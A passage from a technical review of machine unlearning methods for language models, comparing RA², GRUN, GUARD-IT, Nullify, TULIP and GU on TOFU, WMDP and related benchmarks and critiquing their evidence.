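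*RA²* (October 2026) tests unlearned models on harmless questions that touch on the forgotten subject. Ling and colleagues asked the models which pigment makes plants green, and the RMU model correctly answered chlorophyll. When they added a preface with terms such as "biosecurity" to the same question, it answered "This is a saaaa". *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes the related criticism that RMU perturbs a state regardless of which features it contains.

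The method in *RA²*, Retain-Anchored Attraction, sends forget states to places where ordinary text already leads. The argument for it is geometric. Take the original model's retained states near a given forget state, and fit a flat patch to them with centre μ. The squared distance of a state v from the patch is

D(v) = ‖N(v − μ)‖²

where N keeps only the part at right angles to the patch. The later layers have had practice with states on the patch. RMU's destination c·u bears no relation to it, and neither gradient ascent nor NPO controls this distance.

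Now move the state part of the way to a destination ρ that lies within δ of the patch, so that v⁺ = (1 − γ)v + γρ. By the triangle inequality,

√D(v⁺) ≤ (1 − γ)√D(v) + γδ

If the state starts 4 units from the patch, δ is 1, and each step covers a tenth of the way, the bound falls to 3.7 after one step and to about 2 after ten.

This proves little more than that moving towards a point near the patch brings the state nearer to the patch, so the case for the method depends on the experiments. The proof doesn't show that the later layers will then answer a harmless question correctly, or that the fact is gone. For example, the retained state nearest to "this author was born in" might belong to another author who was born in Paris.

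Ling and colleagues keep 5,000 anchors, which are retained token states chosen to lie far apart. The loss pulls each forget token's state towards its three nearest anchors by cosine similarity, with more weight on the nearer ones. In Zephyr-7B, this pull acts at layer 7, and a retain term holds retained states in place at layer 8. The anchors follow the retained states as training changes the model.

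The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last two columns use MMLU questions with WMDP-related content inserted or a WMDP question placed in front, and only the answer to the MMLU question counts towards accuracy.

| Model | WMDP biosecurity (lower is better) | MMLU | MMLU, content inserted | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 |
| with RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
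| with RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 76.2 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 73.0 |
| with RMU | 36.3 | 57.3 | 54.5 | 44.5 |
| with RA² | 31.0 | 66.6 | 66.0 | 50.6 |

On Zephyr-7B, RMU and RA² have almost equal standard scores but differ widely on questions near the forgotten subject. Putting a WMDP question before the prompt reduces the RMU model's accuracy to near chance, and RA² halves that damage. On Qwen3-8B, RA² leads mostly because it does less general harm. Adding the WMDP question lowers the RA² model's score by 16 points from ordinary MMLU, compared with 13 for the RMU model.

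Reversing the pull gives the best evidence that the destination matters. When the sign was flipped so that forget states moved away from the anchors, Zephyr-7B forgot equally well (29.5% on biosecurity) and scored 57.1% on MMLU. But when a WMDP question came first, its MMLU score was 24.0%, compared with 43.0% with attraction. Using 512 anchors instead of 5,000 lowered the attraction score from 43.0% to 37.7%, so it helps to have an anchor close by.

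None of these tests measures whether the model still retains the forgotten text. On MUSE's books, a privacy score based on guessing which texts were in the training data should be near 0, as it is for the retrained model. The score was −57.5 before unlearning and −58.0 after RA², so by this measure RA² hid none of the evidence that the model had trained on the books.

### Acting only on recognised inputs

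A gate can also spare retained questions by changing the model's activations only when it detects a forget input. In *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*, Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary unlearning already does something similar by accident. They compared hidden states for forgotten authors, retained authors and authors the model had never seen. The three groups overlapped before unlearning, but after GradDiff or NPO the forgotten authors lay far from both other groups. In an oracle, meaning a model never trained on the forgotten authors, they should look like other unseen authors. When a prompt combined an ordinary question with one about a forgotten author, the unlearned model often failed the ordinary question too.

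Ren and colleagues therefore build an explicit gate, in a method called GRUN. It freezes the model's weights and changes the hidden state h of the prompt's last token at three layers in the second half of the model:

h ← h + g(h) · Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The matrix R extracts four components of the state, Wh + b gives their new values, and Rᵀ maps the difference between the new and current values back into the full state. The gate g(h), a small trained classifier, scales this shift by a number between 0 and 1, so a retained question with a gate value of 0.01 receives 1% of the shift. Training combines any of the usual unlearning losses with a penalty for misclassifying forget and retain examples.

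On TOFU's 5% split with Llama-3.1-8B, adding GRUN to NPO lowered ROUGE-L on the forget set from 0.20 to 0.02 and raised average utility from 0.75 to 0.89. Most of the gain came from the retain set score, which rose from 0.62 to 0.97. The score on world facts fell from 0.88 to 0.83. The gate had learned to distinguish forgotten authors from retained ones, and questions about things like the capital of France involve neither group.

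GRUN's forget score of 0.02 is also suspiciously low. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, a retrained Llama-2-7B scored 0.39 on the same questions because it still got much of the wording right. The lower score shows strong suppression, but an observer could easily tell such a model from a retrained one.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that needs no training. The method clusters the forget texts by topic using a sentence encoder, a small language model separate from the main one. When a user asks a question, the encoder compares it with the centre of each cluster. If no cosine similarity reaches 0.55, the main model runs unchanged.

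If the gate opens, the method (GUARD-IT) averages the stored activations of the matching clusters into a vector p. It then removes the part of p that lies along the average retained activation h̄_r:

v = p − [(p · h̄_r)/‖h̄_r‖²] h̄_r

GUARD-IT rescales v to the typical length of a hidden state, subtracts a fraction α of it from the current state, and restores the state's original length, so the state only rotates. With α = 0.2, a typical setting, it rotates by at most about 12 degrees.

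The subtraction protects only one average direction, so most of the protection has to come from the gate. When Turani and colleagues applied a single vector to every input of a 1B model, utility fell to zero. With the gate, it stayed within 0.01 of the original in all six combinations of Llama model and forget split. When they kept the gate but replaced the rotation with an instruction to refuse, the model still produced much of the answers it was meant to forget on the 1% split (ROUGE-L 0.80, compared with 0.50 under rotation), so the rotation contributes to the forgetting.

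Forget quality for the 1B model was 0.77 on the 1% split and 0.0014 on the 5% split. Much of this difference may come from the 5% split's larger sample, since the gap that scores 0.0014 there would score about 0.47 on the 1% split. In the same paper's comparison, wherever GRUN's combined score was competitive or its text stayed fluent on the 8B model, it either collapsed or forgot little.

Nullify has no separate gate. It computes a correction from the hidden state h* of the prompt's last token and adds it at every position of the prompt, in ten layers:

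h ← h + α M h*, with M = ΔP

P is a projection that removes the directions in which retained prompts vary most and keeps the other 75%. A retained prompt should have little left after this projection, so its correction should be close to zero. Zhai and colleagues then choose Δ by least squares, so that forget prompts map to

r = average state after "question + true answer" − average state after "question + I don't know"

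With α = −2, the correction moves a forget prompt's hidden state away from the true answer and towards "I don't know". Since every forget prompt has the same target r, the solution for M simplifies to a single direction multiplied by a linear score, as LUNAR's did. The projection makes that score small on retained prompts, so Nullify is in effect a linear gate without a threshold.

This protection is approximate, although Zhai and colleagues describe it as holding by construction. For TOFU's 5% split, the retained prompts include 3,800 questions, whose states could span most of Llama-2-7B's 4,096 dimensions. If they do, a projection that keeps 3,072 dimensions must let part of those states through. Having the projection still matters more than its being approximate, because without it utility dropped from 0.62 to 0.36 even at a much weaker setting.

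On the 5% split, Nullify had a forget quality of 0.96 and a utility of 0.62, and the original and retrained models had the same utility. On the 10% split, its forget quality was 0.58 and its utility was again 0.62. However, the average probability of the retained answers fell from 0.99 to 0.86 on the 5% split. TOFU's utility score, which is a harmonic mean, didn't fall, partly because scores on real authors went up.

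### What a gate protects and what it leaves behind

A gate avoids the original form of the Paris problem because it changes no shared weights and doesn't use the retained question's answer. A question about the capital of France is affected only if the gate misclassifies it as one about a forgotten author, and the two are easy to tell apart. A question about another invented author's birthplace is harder to classify correctly, and a harmless question about the forgotten author is harder still. GUARD-IT's sentence encoder is poorly suited to that last distinction because it places texts on the same topic close together.

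Both utility and forgetting therefore depend largely on the gate's accuracy. GUARD-IT's gate opened for only 1% of unrelated inputs, but it also opened for only 86% of the forget questions. The other 14% went to the original model, which can still answer them. When Turani and colleagues wrapped the forget questions in jailbreak prompts, the gate opened for only 74% of them. Nullify's soft gate also lets some answers through. Despite the method's excellent forget quality, its answers to plain forget questions contained the correct phrase 25% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the retrained model.

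The gate can also reveal which data it was meant to hide. In four of five tests of whether an attacker can identify training data, GUARD-IT lowered the attacker's success rate from nearly 100% to about 25%, where chance is 50%. An attacker who knows about the defence can reverse every guess and be right about 75% of the time.

In all three methods, the original weights still contain the fact, so anyone who has them can leave out the added module and recover the original model. Turani and colleagues recommend GUARD-IT only for models whose weights stay private, and point out that the stored vectors also need protection because they come from the forget data. Ren and colleagues concede that GRUN does not truly unlearn. Suppressing a fact when someone uses the model may be enough for a company that serves its model over the internet, but not for one that publishes the weights or has to show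 that it has erased the data.

RMU, LUNAR and RA² change the weights, so the fact is harder to restore than when a module can simply be taken out. But changing the weights doesn't prove that the fact is gone, as RA²'s unchanged privacy score shows. Reisizadeh and colleagues also used probes to recover forgotten content from models with edited weights. RMU, LUNAR and RA² all apply their edit at the same depth for every forget input. In most of Kim and colleagues' tests, RMU and LUNAR were less effective at forgetting than a method that chooses the layer for each input.

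## The layer where the answer forms, and unlearning at that layer

RMU, LUNAR and RA² each work at one depth for the whole forget set. Kim and colleagues argue that the model settles different answers in that set at different depths, so a single depth may not suit them all. They divide the production of an answer token into two stages. In formation, the earlier layers write the token into the hidden state at the last position of the prompt. In readout, the remaining layers only turn that hidden state into output.

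Suppose a 32-layer model has formed the answer "Paris" for the invented author by layer 20. The last 12 layers then process that answer in much the same way as they do for the capital of France, so changing them to suppress the answer about the author could also damage the one about France. Changing only the first 20 layers might avoid that.

### How an answer takes shape

The idea that a model settles on a token before its last layer is several years old. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, studied the feed-forward block in each layer, which adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the hidden state:

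update = Σ m_i v_i

The vectors v_i are part of the model's weights, and the coefficients m_i depend on the input. Ignoring normalisation, each term changes the logit of token t by m_i (w_t · v_i), so a researcher can list the words a vector promotes. For example, one vector in GPT-2 promoted words for food and drink. The blocks mainly promoted likely tokens and did little to suppress the others. In a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia examples, Geva and colleagues counted 1,579 events in which a block below GPT-2's last layer moved the model's eventual choice into first place, where it stayed.

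Two papers from 2024 applied this kind of analysis to unlearning. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguish fact lookup, in which feed-forward blocks add an athlete's sport to the hidden state at the athlete's name, from attribute extraction, in which later components carry the sport to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer. To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained probes to predict the sport from each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose sharply. They then trained only the feed-forward blocks in those layers to give 16 or 64 athletes a wrong sport, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

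They compared editing the lookup blocks with editing the components that had the largest measured effect on the output. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited in the components with the largest effect on the output recovered up to 63% of the lost knowledge, compared with about 20% for models edited in the lookup blocks. Probes on the early layers of the models in the first group could still identify the true sport almost every time. Lookup editing did not do better on every task, however. When the task was to change the sport of all basketball players at once, most ways of choosing components did about equally well.

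In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) took models that had unlearned concepts such as Harry Potter and restored one kind of component from the original model, a few layers at a time. Restoring the vectors v_i recovered less than 0.1% of the lost output, whichever layers they chose, while restoring the coefficients m_i in the last two or three layers recovered 80% or more. They concluded that fine-tuning leaves the stored knowledge intact and changes how the model retrieves it, mostly in the final layers. The more the models forgot, the more their answers to unrelated questions also changed.

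This is the best earlier evidence that the late layers are responsible, but it is incomplete. A late coefficient depends on the hidden state from earlier layers, so restoring its original value also undoes the effect of any change that training made in those layers. The experiment shows that the late coefficients carry the effect of unlearning, but the weights responsible for it could be in earlier layers.

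Knowing where a fact is stored doesn't guarantee that editing there works best. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that a standard method for locating facts was a poor guide to where to edit them. Guo and colleagues reply that this finding applies to localization methods that measure effects on the output, and their own results for those methods agree with it.

Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so it is hard to check who is right. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore built models in which the location was known. They trained personal details of invented people into randomly chosen weights, using 5% of the eligible weights for each group of people, and then ran existing unlearning methods. They scored each method by the chance that it had changed a weight holding the forgotten details more than a weight elsewhere, so random changes would score 0.5.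 SimNPO suppressed the details well but scored only 0.515. GradDiff scored 0.915 when they specified which weights it should change. This version of GradDiff also leaked least on email addresses after further fine-tuning, although SimNPO did equally well on phone and licence numbers.

So precise editing can help when the location is known. But the chosen weights in *LACUNA* were scattered through nearly all the layers, so a developer can't use its results to choose which layer to edit. Boglioni and colleagues also accept that memories may not be so separate in an ordinary model.

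### Grafting a hidden state into the oracle

Kim and colleagues support their two-stage account with what they call a hijacking experiment. They used two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a target model that had learned all of TOFU and an oracle that had learned all but the 5% forget set. For each token of each answer in the forget set, they gave both models the same context. At one layer, they replaced the oracle's hidden state at the last position with the target model's, then let the oracle finish the calculation.

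The oracle predicts 61% of the answer tokens correctly without the graft and all of them with it. Only one vector passes from the target model to the oracle, so that vector must contain the information the oracle lacked.

This improves on ordinary activation patching, in which a researcher copies hidden states between runs of a model. In a typical experiment with the prompt "The Space Needle is located in", the researcher adds noise to the subject until the model no longer answers "Seattle", then restores clean hidden states layer by layer to see which ones bring the answer back. But the model's weights still store the fact, so a restored state may contain only a hint from which the later layers recall the rest. The oracle's later layers never learned the forgotten facts, so they can't recall them from a hint.

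The perfect score of 1.00 is less impressive than it looks, because if the graft happens at the last layer, the oracle would give the target model's answer almost automatically. Only the final normalisation and the output matrix come after that layer, and these should be nearly the same in two fine-tuned copies of one model. The score's significance depends on how early the graft starts to work, but Kim and colleagues don't state which layer the score refers to.

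A successful graft also doesn't prove that the token itself is already in the hidden state. The oracle was not trained on the author's biography, but it can recall that Paris is the capital of France. If the grafted state contained only "born in the French capital", the oracle could still produce "Paris". Its later layers would then be recalling a fact about Paris, so "readout" would be a misleading name for what they do. A developer who wanted to protect that recall would still have good reason to leave those layers alone.

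The experiment also shows only that the hidden state is enough to produce the answer. The target model may be able to produce it in other ways. Its later layers can still attend to the positions of the author's name, and could retrieve "Paris" from there again if an edit removed it from the last position.

A graft in the opposite direction tests for this. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, put hidden states from the oracle into the target model at the positions that predict the key words of the answer. They measured how far the log-probability of the true answer fell. A large drop means the target model's later layers cannot make up for what the graft removed.

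They use this to score unlearned models. Let Δ_ℓ be the drop when the states at layer ℓ come from the oracle, and Δ′_ℓ the drop when they come from the unlearned model. The score for one fact is

UDS = Σ Δ_ℓ · clip(Δ′_ℓ / Δ_ℓ) / Σ Δ_ℓ

where "clip" limits the ratio to between 0 and 1 and the sums cover the layers where Δ_ℓ is above 0.05. For example, if the oracle's states cause drops of 1 and 3 at two layers and the unlearned model's cause drops of 0.5 and 3, the score is 3.5/4, or 0.875. On TOFU's 10% split, a 1B model trained without a tenth of the forget set scored 0.15, and one trained without half of it scored 0.50. The score thus roughly follows how much of the knowledge is missing.

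Lee and colleagues did not set out to test the two-stage account, but running both grafts on the same facts would show whether the target model still has another route to the answer beyond the layer where hijacking starts to succeed.

### The formation–readout boundary

The formation–readout boundary of a context x with answer token t is the earliest layer from which hijacking succeeds at that layer and at every later one. Kim and colleagues write it as

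ℓ*(x) = min { ℓ : argmax_v [M̃_{k+1:L}(h_k(x))]_v = t for all k ≥ ℓ }

Here h_k(x) is the target model's hidden state after layer k, M̃_{k+1:L} is the oracle's remaining layers and output matrix, and argmax picks the token with the highest logit. Suppose grafting fails at every layer up to 11, works at layer 12, fails at 13, and works from 14 onward. The boundary is layer 14 rather than 12 because grafting fails again at 13.

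The measured boundary varies widely across the 39% of answer tokens that the oracle gets wrong by itself. Some of this spread could come from a token's place in the answer. Once the model has written "Hina", it may settle on "Ameen" at an earlier layer than it needed for the first name. If so, the boundary varies less between facts than between tokens, though the differences between tokens still matter for a method that acts on every token.

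A developer has no oracle, because making one requires retraining the model. Kim and colleagues therefore use the logit lens to estimate the boundary from the target model alone. Their estimate, ℓ̂(x), is the earliest layer from which t stays the logit lens's top token through the final layer.

They compared the logit lens with the tuned lens and the J-lens, two newer methods for reading tokens from hidden states, both of which need training. For each forgotten token, they labelled the hidden states from the true boundary onward as positive and the earlier ones as negative. The token's logit separated the two groups best under the logit lens. They attribute this to trained lenses learning to predict the answer before the model has finished forming it. Training on 1,000 short texts took 14 GPU hours for the J-lens and 0.06 for the tuned lens, so training time is a serious drawback only for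 the J-lens.

The test shows how the lenses rank but not how large the error is. A token's positive states always lie deeper than its negative ones, so any score that rises with depth would separate them to some extent. The test also ranks hidden states by the target's logit, whereas the estimate depends on whether that logit is the highest of any token's. It would be more useful to know how many layers the estimate is typically off by.

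### Removing the answer at the boundary

TULIP uses this estimate to choose a layer for each token to be forgotten, and tries to remove the answer from the hidden state there. Its forget loss is

L_forget = average over forget tokens of cos²(φ(h_ℓ̂), w_t)

where φ is the model's final normalisation and h_ℓ̂ is the hidden state at the estimated boundary. When the cosine is zero, so is the token's logit under the logit lens. The gradient shrinks along with the cosine. If c is the cosine, its length is proportional to c·√(1 − c²), so the push at a cosine of 0.1 is about a third of the push at 0.3. This gives TULIP a natural place to stop.

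Backpropagation only reaches weights that helped to produce the quantity in the loss. A hidden state at layer 20 depends on layers 1 to 20, so the forget loss cannot change layers 21 to 32. (The loss also contains w_t. Unless the developer freezes the output matrix, training could lower the cosine by turning the row for "Paris" away from the author's hidden state, which would affect every "Paris" context.)

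Stopping at the boundary protects less than it might seem to, because the boundary differs between inputs. Say the model forms the answer about France by layer 12 and the answer about the author by layer 20. Layers 13 to 20 then belong to formation for the author and to readout for France, and unlearning the author's birthplace can change all of them. TULIP therefore adds a retain loss at every layer:

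L_retain = average over retain examples of (1/L) Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ(x_r) − h_ℓ^ref(x_r)‖²

where L is the number of layers and "ref" marks the model before unlearning. The full loss is λ·L_forget + L_retain, and λ is the only setting that Kim and colleagues tuned for TULIP.

The question about France isn't in TOFU's retain set, so the retain loss protects it only indirectly. TULIP also still pushes hidden states away from w_t, so the damage to another "Paris" context still depends on how similar the two contexts' activations are. A lower layer could help if activations there are less alike. That is plausible, because the two contexts' hidden states don't yet share a large "Paris" component before the boundary, but Kim and colleagues don't test it.

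The loss as defined also covers every token of a forgotten answer, so it trains the model to remove "was" and "in" from the hidden state as well as "Paris". TULIP's answers are still fluent, perhaps because the later layers can restore these words.

The same ability of later layers also makes it uncertain whether the fact itself has been removed. The answer forms at the last position through two stages that Guo and colleagues separate, lookup at the author's name and extraction to the end of the prompt. Training can satisfy TULIP's loss by disrupting either stage. If it disrupts only extraction, "Paris" remains in the hidden state at the name, where a differently structured prompt or a little fine-tuning might recover it. Probing the hidden states at the name would show which stage was disrupted.

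### Results on the three benchmarks

For each setting, the table compares TULIP with whichever of five other methods (GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and LUNAR) had the highest forget quality. All figures are averages over three runs, and utility is the average ROUGE-L score described earlier.

| Model and task | TULIP: forget quality | TULIP: utility | Best rival: forget quality | Best rival: utility |
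|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TOFU 1% | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.84 (SimNPO) | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TOFU 5% | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.54 (LUNAR) | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TOFU 10% | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.16 (LUNAR) | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TOFU 1% | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.64 (LUNAR) | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TOFU 5% | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.39 (RMU) | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TOFU 10% | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.37 (LUNAR) | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, TOFU 1% | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.44 (LUNAR) | 0.63 |
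| Llama-3.2-1B, TOFU 5% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.36 (RMU) | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, TOFU 10% | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.11 (LUNAR) | 0.55 |
| Llama-2-7B, PISTOL | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.25 (SimNPO) | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PISTOL | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.20 (RMU) | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-4B, PISTOL | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.75 (GradDiff) | 0.81 |

TULIP has the highest forget quality in ten of the twelve settings and usually keeps more utility. Its lead is clearest on the 8B model with the two larger forget sets, where most older methods fall to nearly zero. The exceptions are on the 3B model, where LUNAR forgets better on the 10% split but with much lower utility, and RMU is about level with TULIP on both measures on the 5% split.

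The tie on Qwen3-4B is less surprising given that PISTOL's forget set has only 20 questions, which limits the p-value to a few possible values. A largest gap of 0.20 between the two curves gives a p-value of 0.83, and a gap of 0.25 gives 0.57. Two runs at 0.83 and one at 0.57 average 0.75, which appears three times in the PISTOL rows.

For every method, Kim and colleagues chose the settings that forgot best in the run with random seed 0, then repeated the run with two other seeds. Choosing by forgetting alone may have made some competing methods lose utility that more balanced settings would have kept. Because the settings were chosen on seed 0, results from that seed alone also tend to overstate a method's performance. On the 5% split with the 8B model, TULIP scored 0.997 with seed 0, and the other two runs must have averaged about 0.84.

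When asked for the geology author born in Karachi, TULIP gave the same wrong name as the oracle, while GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO gave the true name or a garbled form of it. NPO and SimNPO don't always fail this way, since they also gave the same wrong name as the oracle when asked about an author from Tokyo.

TULIP's results on WMDP are mixed. It lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 42.7% to 26.7%, close to chance, with almost no loss on the general exam MMLU (58.8% to 58.5%). SimNPO reached 26.8% but lost 2.5 points on MMLU. On the biosecurity questions, TULIP did best of the six methods, lowering accuracy to 37.0%, but that is still well above chance, and MMLU fell by 6 points.

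RMU's biosecurity result in this comparison, 45.2% with an MMLU score of 51.2%, is much worse than others have obtained with the same model. In Ling and colleagues' tests, RMU reached 28.6% with an MMLU score of 56.5%, better than TULIP on both measures. Kim and colleagues used retain texts closer to the forgotten subject, which makes the task harder. But on WMDP they also searched only layers 20 to 25 for RMU, which is usually applied at layer 7 in Zephyr-7B. RMU tends to work less well in such deep layers, so their test can't establish that TULIP beats it on WMDP.

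TULIP's utility figures don't separate out same-token knowledge either, even on PISTOL, where forgotten and kept contracts share some answers.

### How much the choice of layer matters

TULIP differs from its rivals in its forget loss and its retain loss as well as in its choice of layer, so the main results can't show which difference matters. Kim and colleagues therefore moved the rivals' own forget losses to the estimated boundary. LUNAR was left out because its procedure trains a single layer in isolation. For a method like GradDiff, moving the loss presumably means computing the answer's probability with the logit lens at that layer. These are results from seed 0 only, on the 5% split with Llama-3.1-8B:

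| Method | Utility, original | Utility, at the boundary | Forget quality, original | Forget quality, at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.797 | 0.944 | 0.000000004 | 0.0001 |
| NPO | 0.859 | 0.945 | 0.394 | 0.545 |
| SimNPO | 0.875 | 0.940 | 0.003 | 0.112 |
| RMU | 0.942 | 0.937 | 0.088 | 0.394 |

All three output-level methods rise to about the oracle's utility of 0.943. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that sparing the readout layers preserves general ability.

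GradDiff's result supports that only weakly. With 200 questions, its forget quality corresponds to a gap between the curves of about 0.32 before the move and 0.22 after it, and a model needs a gap below about 0.14 to pass. A model that had unlearned nothing would also have high utility and a forget quality near zero, so GradDiff's utility may have recovered partly because the method was no longer changing the model much.

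NPO is the better case because it passes the forgetting test in both forms and its utility rises from 0.859 to 0.945. Its 0.15 gain in forget quality may be chance, though, since the score's standard deviation between seeds was 0.17. RMU's forget quality rises by more than its usual variation, but RMU already left the later layers unchanged, so its improvement must come from choosing a better depth for each input.

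Kim and colleagues also tested TULIP's loss at one fixed layer for the whole forget set, repeating the test at different depths. Utility stayed stable at most depths, whereas it should have fallen as the loss moved deeper if updates to late layers caused the damage. Forget quality was best near the penultimate layer, but still lower than that of TULIP with the layer chosen separately for each input.

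Their explanation is that a deep loss covers the boundaries of more inputs, which helps forgetting at first. For inputs with an early boundary, though, it also reaches readout layers, where it conflicts with the retain loss. Because the retain loss keeps utility up, the conflict weakens forgetting instead. That may be right, but it makes the claim about late layers hard to refute, because either lower utility or weaker forgetting would support it.

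As a general rule, the claim that late layers do the damage doesn't fit the fixed-layer test.

 

Both tests fit a narrower claim, that late updates may do harm mainly when nothing holds retained hidden states in place. TULIP's retain loss holds those states in place at every layer, while the output-level methods train retained answers only at the output. Two experiments would separate the effect of depth from the effect of the retain loss. One would run GradDiff's forget loss at the output with TULIP's retain loss, and the other would run TULIP's forget loss at a late layer with GradDiff's retain loss.

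The fixed-layer test also can't isolate the effect of late updates, because training with a loss at the penultimate layer updates nearly all the layers below it too. Isolating that effect would require freezing those lower layers.

Kim and colleagues also shifted the loss a fixed number of layers before or after each input's estimated boundary, and forget quality was highest with no shift. They suggest that later layers can rebuild the answer when the loss is applied before the boundary, and that the update disturbs readout when it is applied after. This is the most direct evidence for choosing the layer separately for each input, but both depth tests used only seed 0, which was also used to tune TULIP.

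Other work agrees that the layer matters but chooses it differently. *KUDA* (2026) reports that results depend strongly on the layers a method edits, and that deeper layers are not better. It favours layers whose feed-forward blocks have a large causal effect on the answer. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, score each layer by a ratio of gradient lengths:

Sig(ℓ) = ‖gradient of the forget loss‖ / (‖gradient of the retain loss‖ + ε)

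where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Their method, FOM-UL, updates only the layers with the highest scores and adds more if the model hasn't forgotten enough. It uses one set of layers for the whole forget set, so it cannot adapt to a boundary that varies between inputs. The ratio also ignores the direction of the gradients. A layer can score well even if its forget and retain gradients point the same way, and that overlap is what harms retained answers.

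### Rephrased questions and rounded weights

TULIP's forgetting carries over to reworded questions. On the 5% split, rephrasing the forget questions lowered its forget quality from 0.89 to 0.81, LUNAR's from 0.54 to 0.34, and NPO's from 0.24 to 0.06.

Developers often round a model's weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory, and earlier work found that this can bring back unlearned knowledge. TULIP's forget quality was 0.92 after 8-bit rounding but 0.30 after 4-bit rounding, behind LUNAR (0.45) and RMU (0.35). Its utility stayed at 0.93. A forget quality of 0.30 still passes the test, and corresponds to a gap between the curves of about 0.10 instead of 0.06. RMU's forget quality rose from 0.14 to 0.50 under 8-bit rounding. Rounding is very unlikely to have made the model unlearn, so not every change in these scores reflects recovered or lost knowledge.

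Ranjan and colleagues describe how rounding can undo an edit. With a step size of 0.1, weights of 0.23 and 0.24 both round to 0.2, so if unlearning moves a weight from 0.23 to 0.24, rounding removes the edit. But a weight that moves from 0.245 to 0.255 jumps from 0.2 to 0.3. If weights lie evenly between the steps, a change of a tenth of a step disappears in nine weights out of ten and becomes ten times as large in the tenth. The edit is preserved on average, but with a lot of added noise. That could be a particular problem for TULIP, which relies on removing one precise direction.

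FOM-UL is meant to resist rounding by making larger changes to fewer layers. On a scale from 0 to 10, its residual memorisation on Llama-3.2-1B rose from 1.24 at full precision to 2.04 at 8 bits and 2.44 at 4 bits. LUNAR's rose from 1.28 at full precision to 3.88 at 4 bits. But the score for SURE, an earlier method that Ranjan and colleagues combined with NPO, rose only from 1.60 to 2.42, so FOM-UL lost its lead over that method at 4 bits. Their figures should be treated with caution because the original model has exactly the same four scores on four different datasets.

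## Removing the shared part of an update before it is applied

TULIP tries to limit damage by choosing the layer at which it removes each answer. Another group of methods computes an update from a forgetting loss as usual, then removes the part that would also change retained knowledge. Finding that part is the hard step, because a developer can check only a small sample of what the model should keep.

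### Right angles to the retain gradients

For a small update Δθ to the model's weights, the change in the retain loss is approximately

change in retain loss ≈ g_r · Δθ

where g_r is the gradient of that loss. If the two vectors are at right angles, the loss stays where it is. The theorem from *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* mentioned earlier extends this to a whole retain set: to first order, every example's loss stays unchanged if and only if the update is orthogonal to the span of their gradients. The paper's method, GU, splits each forgetting update into a component inside that span and a component at right angles to it, and applies only the second. Ordinary training on the retain set continues alongside.

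Take a model with two weights. A forgetting method proposes the step u = (3, 1), and the retain gradient is (1, 1). The step would raise the retain loss by 3 + 1 = 4. Its component along the retain gradient is

(u · g_r / g_r · g_r) g_r = (4/2) (1, 1) = (2, 2)

Subtracting this leaves (1, −1), whose inner product with the retain gradient is zero.

Adam's rescaling complicates matters. If it halves the second weight's step after the projection, (1, −1) becomes (1, −0.5), which raises the retain loss by 0.5. GU avoids this by measuring angles in the optimiser's geometry. It replaces the usual inner product with uᵀHv, where the matrix H undoes Adam's rescaling, and projects Adam's step with

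P = I − U(UᵀHU)⁻¹UᵀH

The columns of U are retain gradients after the same rescaling. In the example, Adam's step would be (3, 0.5). The projection turns it into about (0.67, −0.67), which again leaves the retain loss unchanged. In practice, GU approximates H with one number per weight and adds less than 3% to the training time.

On TOFU's 5% split with Llama-3.2-3B, adding GU to SimNPO lowered extraction strength on the forget set from 0.25 to 0.11 and raised it on the retain set from 0.61 to 0.80. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, SimNPO alone reduced accuracy only from 44.5% to 41.9%, and adding GU made almost no difference (41.8%). With weighted gradient ascent, GU prevented a severe loss of general ability, but partly by reducing how much the model forgot. The MMLU score was 55.0% with GU and 25.5% without it, while accuracy on the dangerous questions was 38.2% with GU and 24.6% without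 it.

GU did less well in an independent test by Zhang and colleagues, who developed the competing method SAGE. They added GU to three other losses on a 1B model, and extraction strength on the retain set was lower with GU than without it in eight of nine combinations of loss and forget split. They may not have tuned a competitor's method carefully, and they did not test it with SimNPO, where the GU paper reports its strongest results. Still, GU's gains seem to depend a good deal on the set-up.

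### What the sample leaves exposed

The theorem holds only for small steps. After a projected step of length s, the retain loss can still rise by up to Ms²/2, where M is an upper bound on the loss's curvature. Halving the step length cuts this bound to a quarter, so covering the same distance in twice as many steps halves the bound on the total increase. A developer can therefore reduce this error by taking more, smaller steps.

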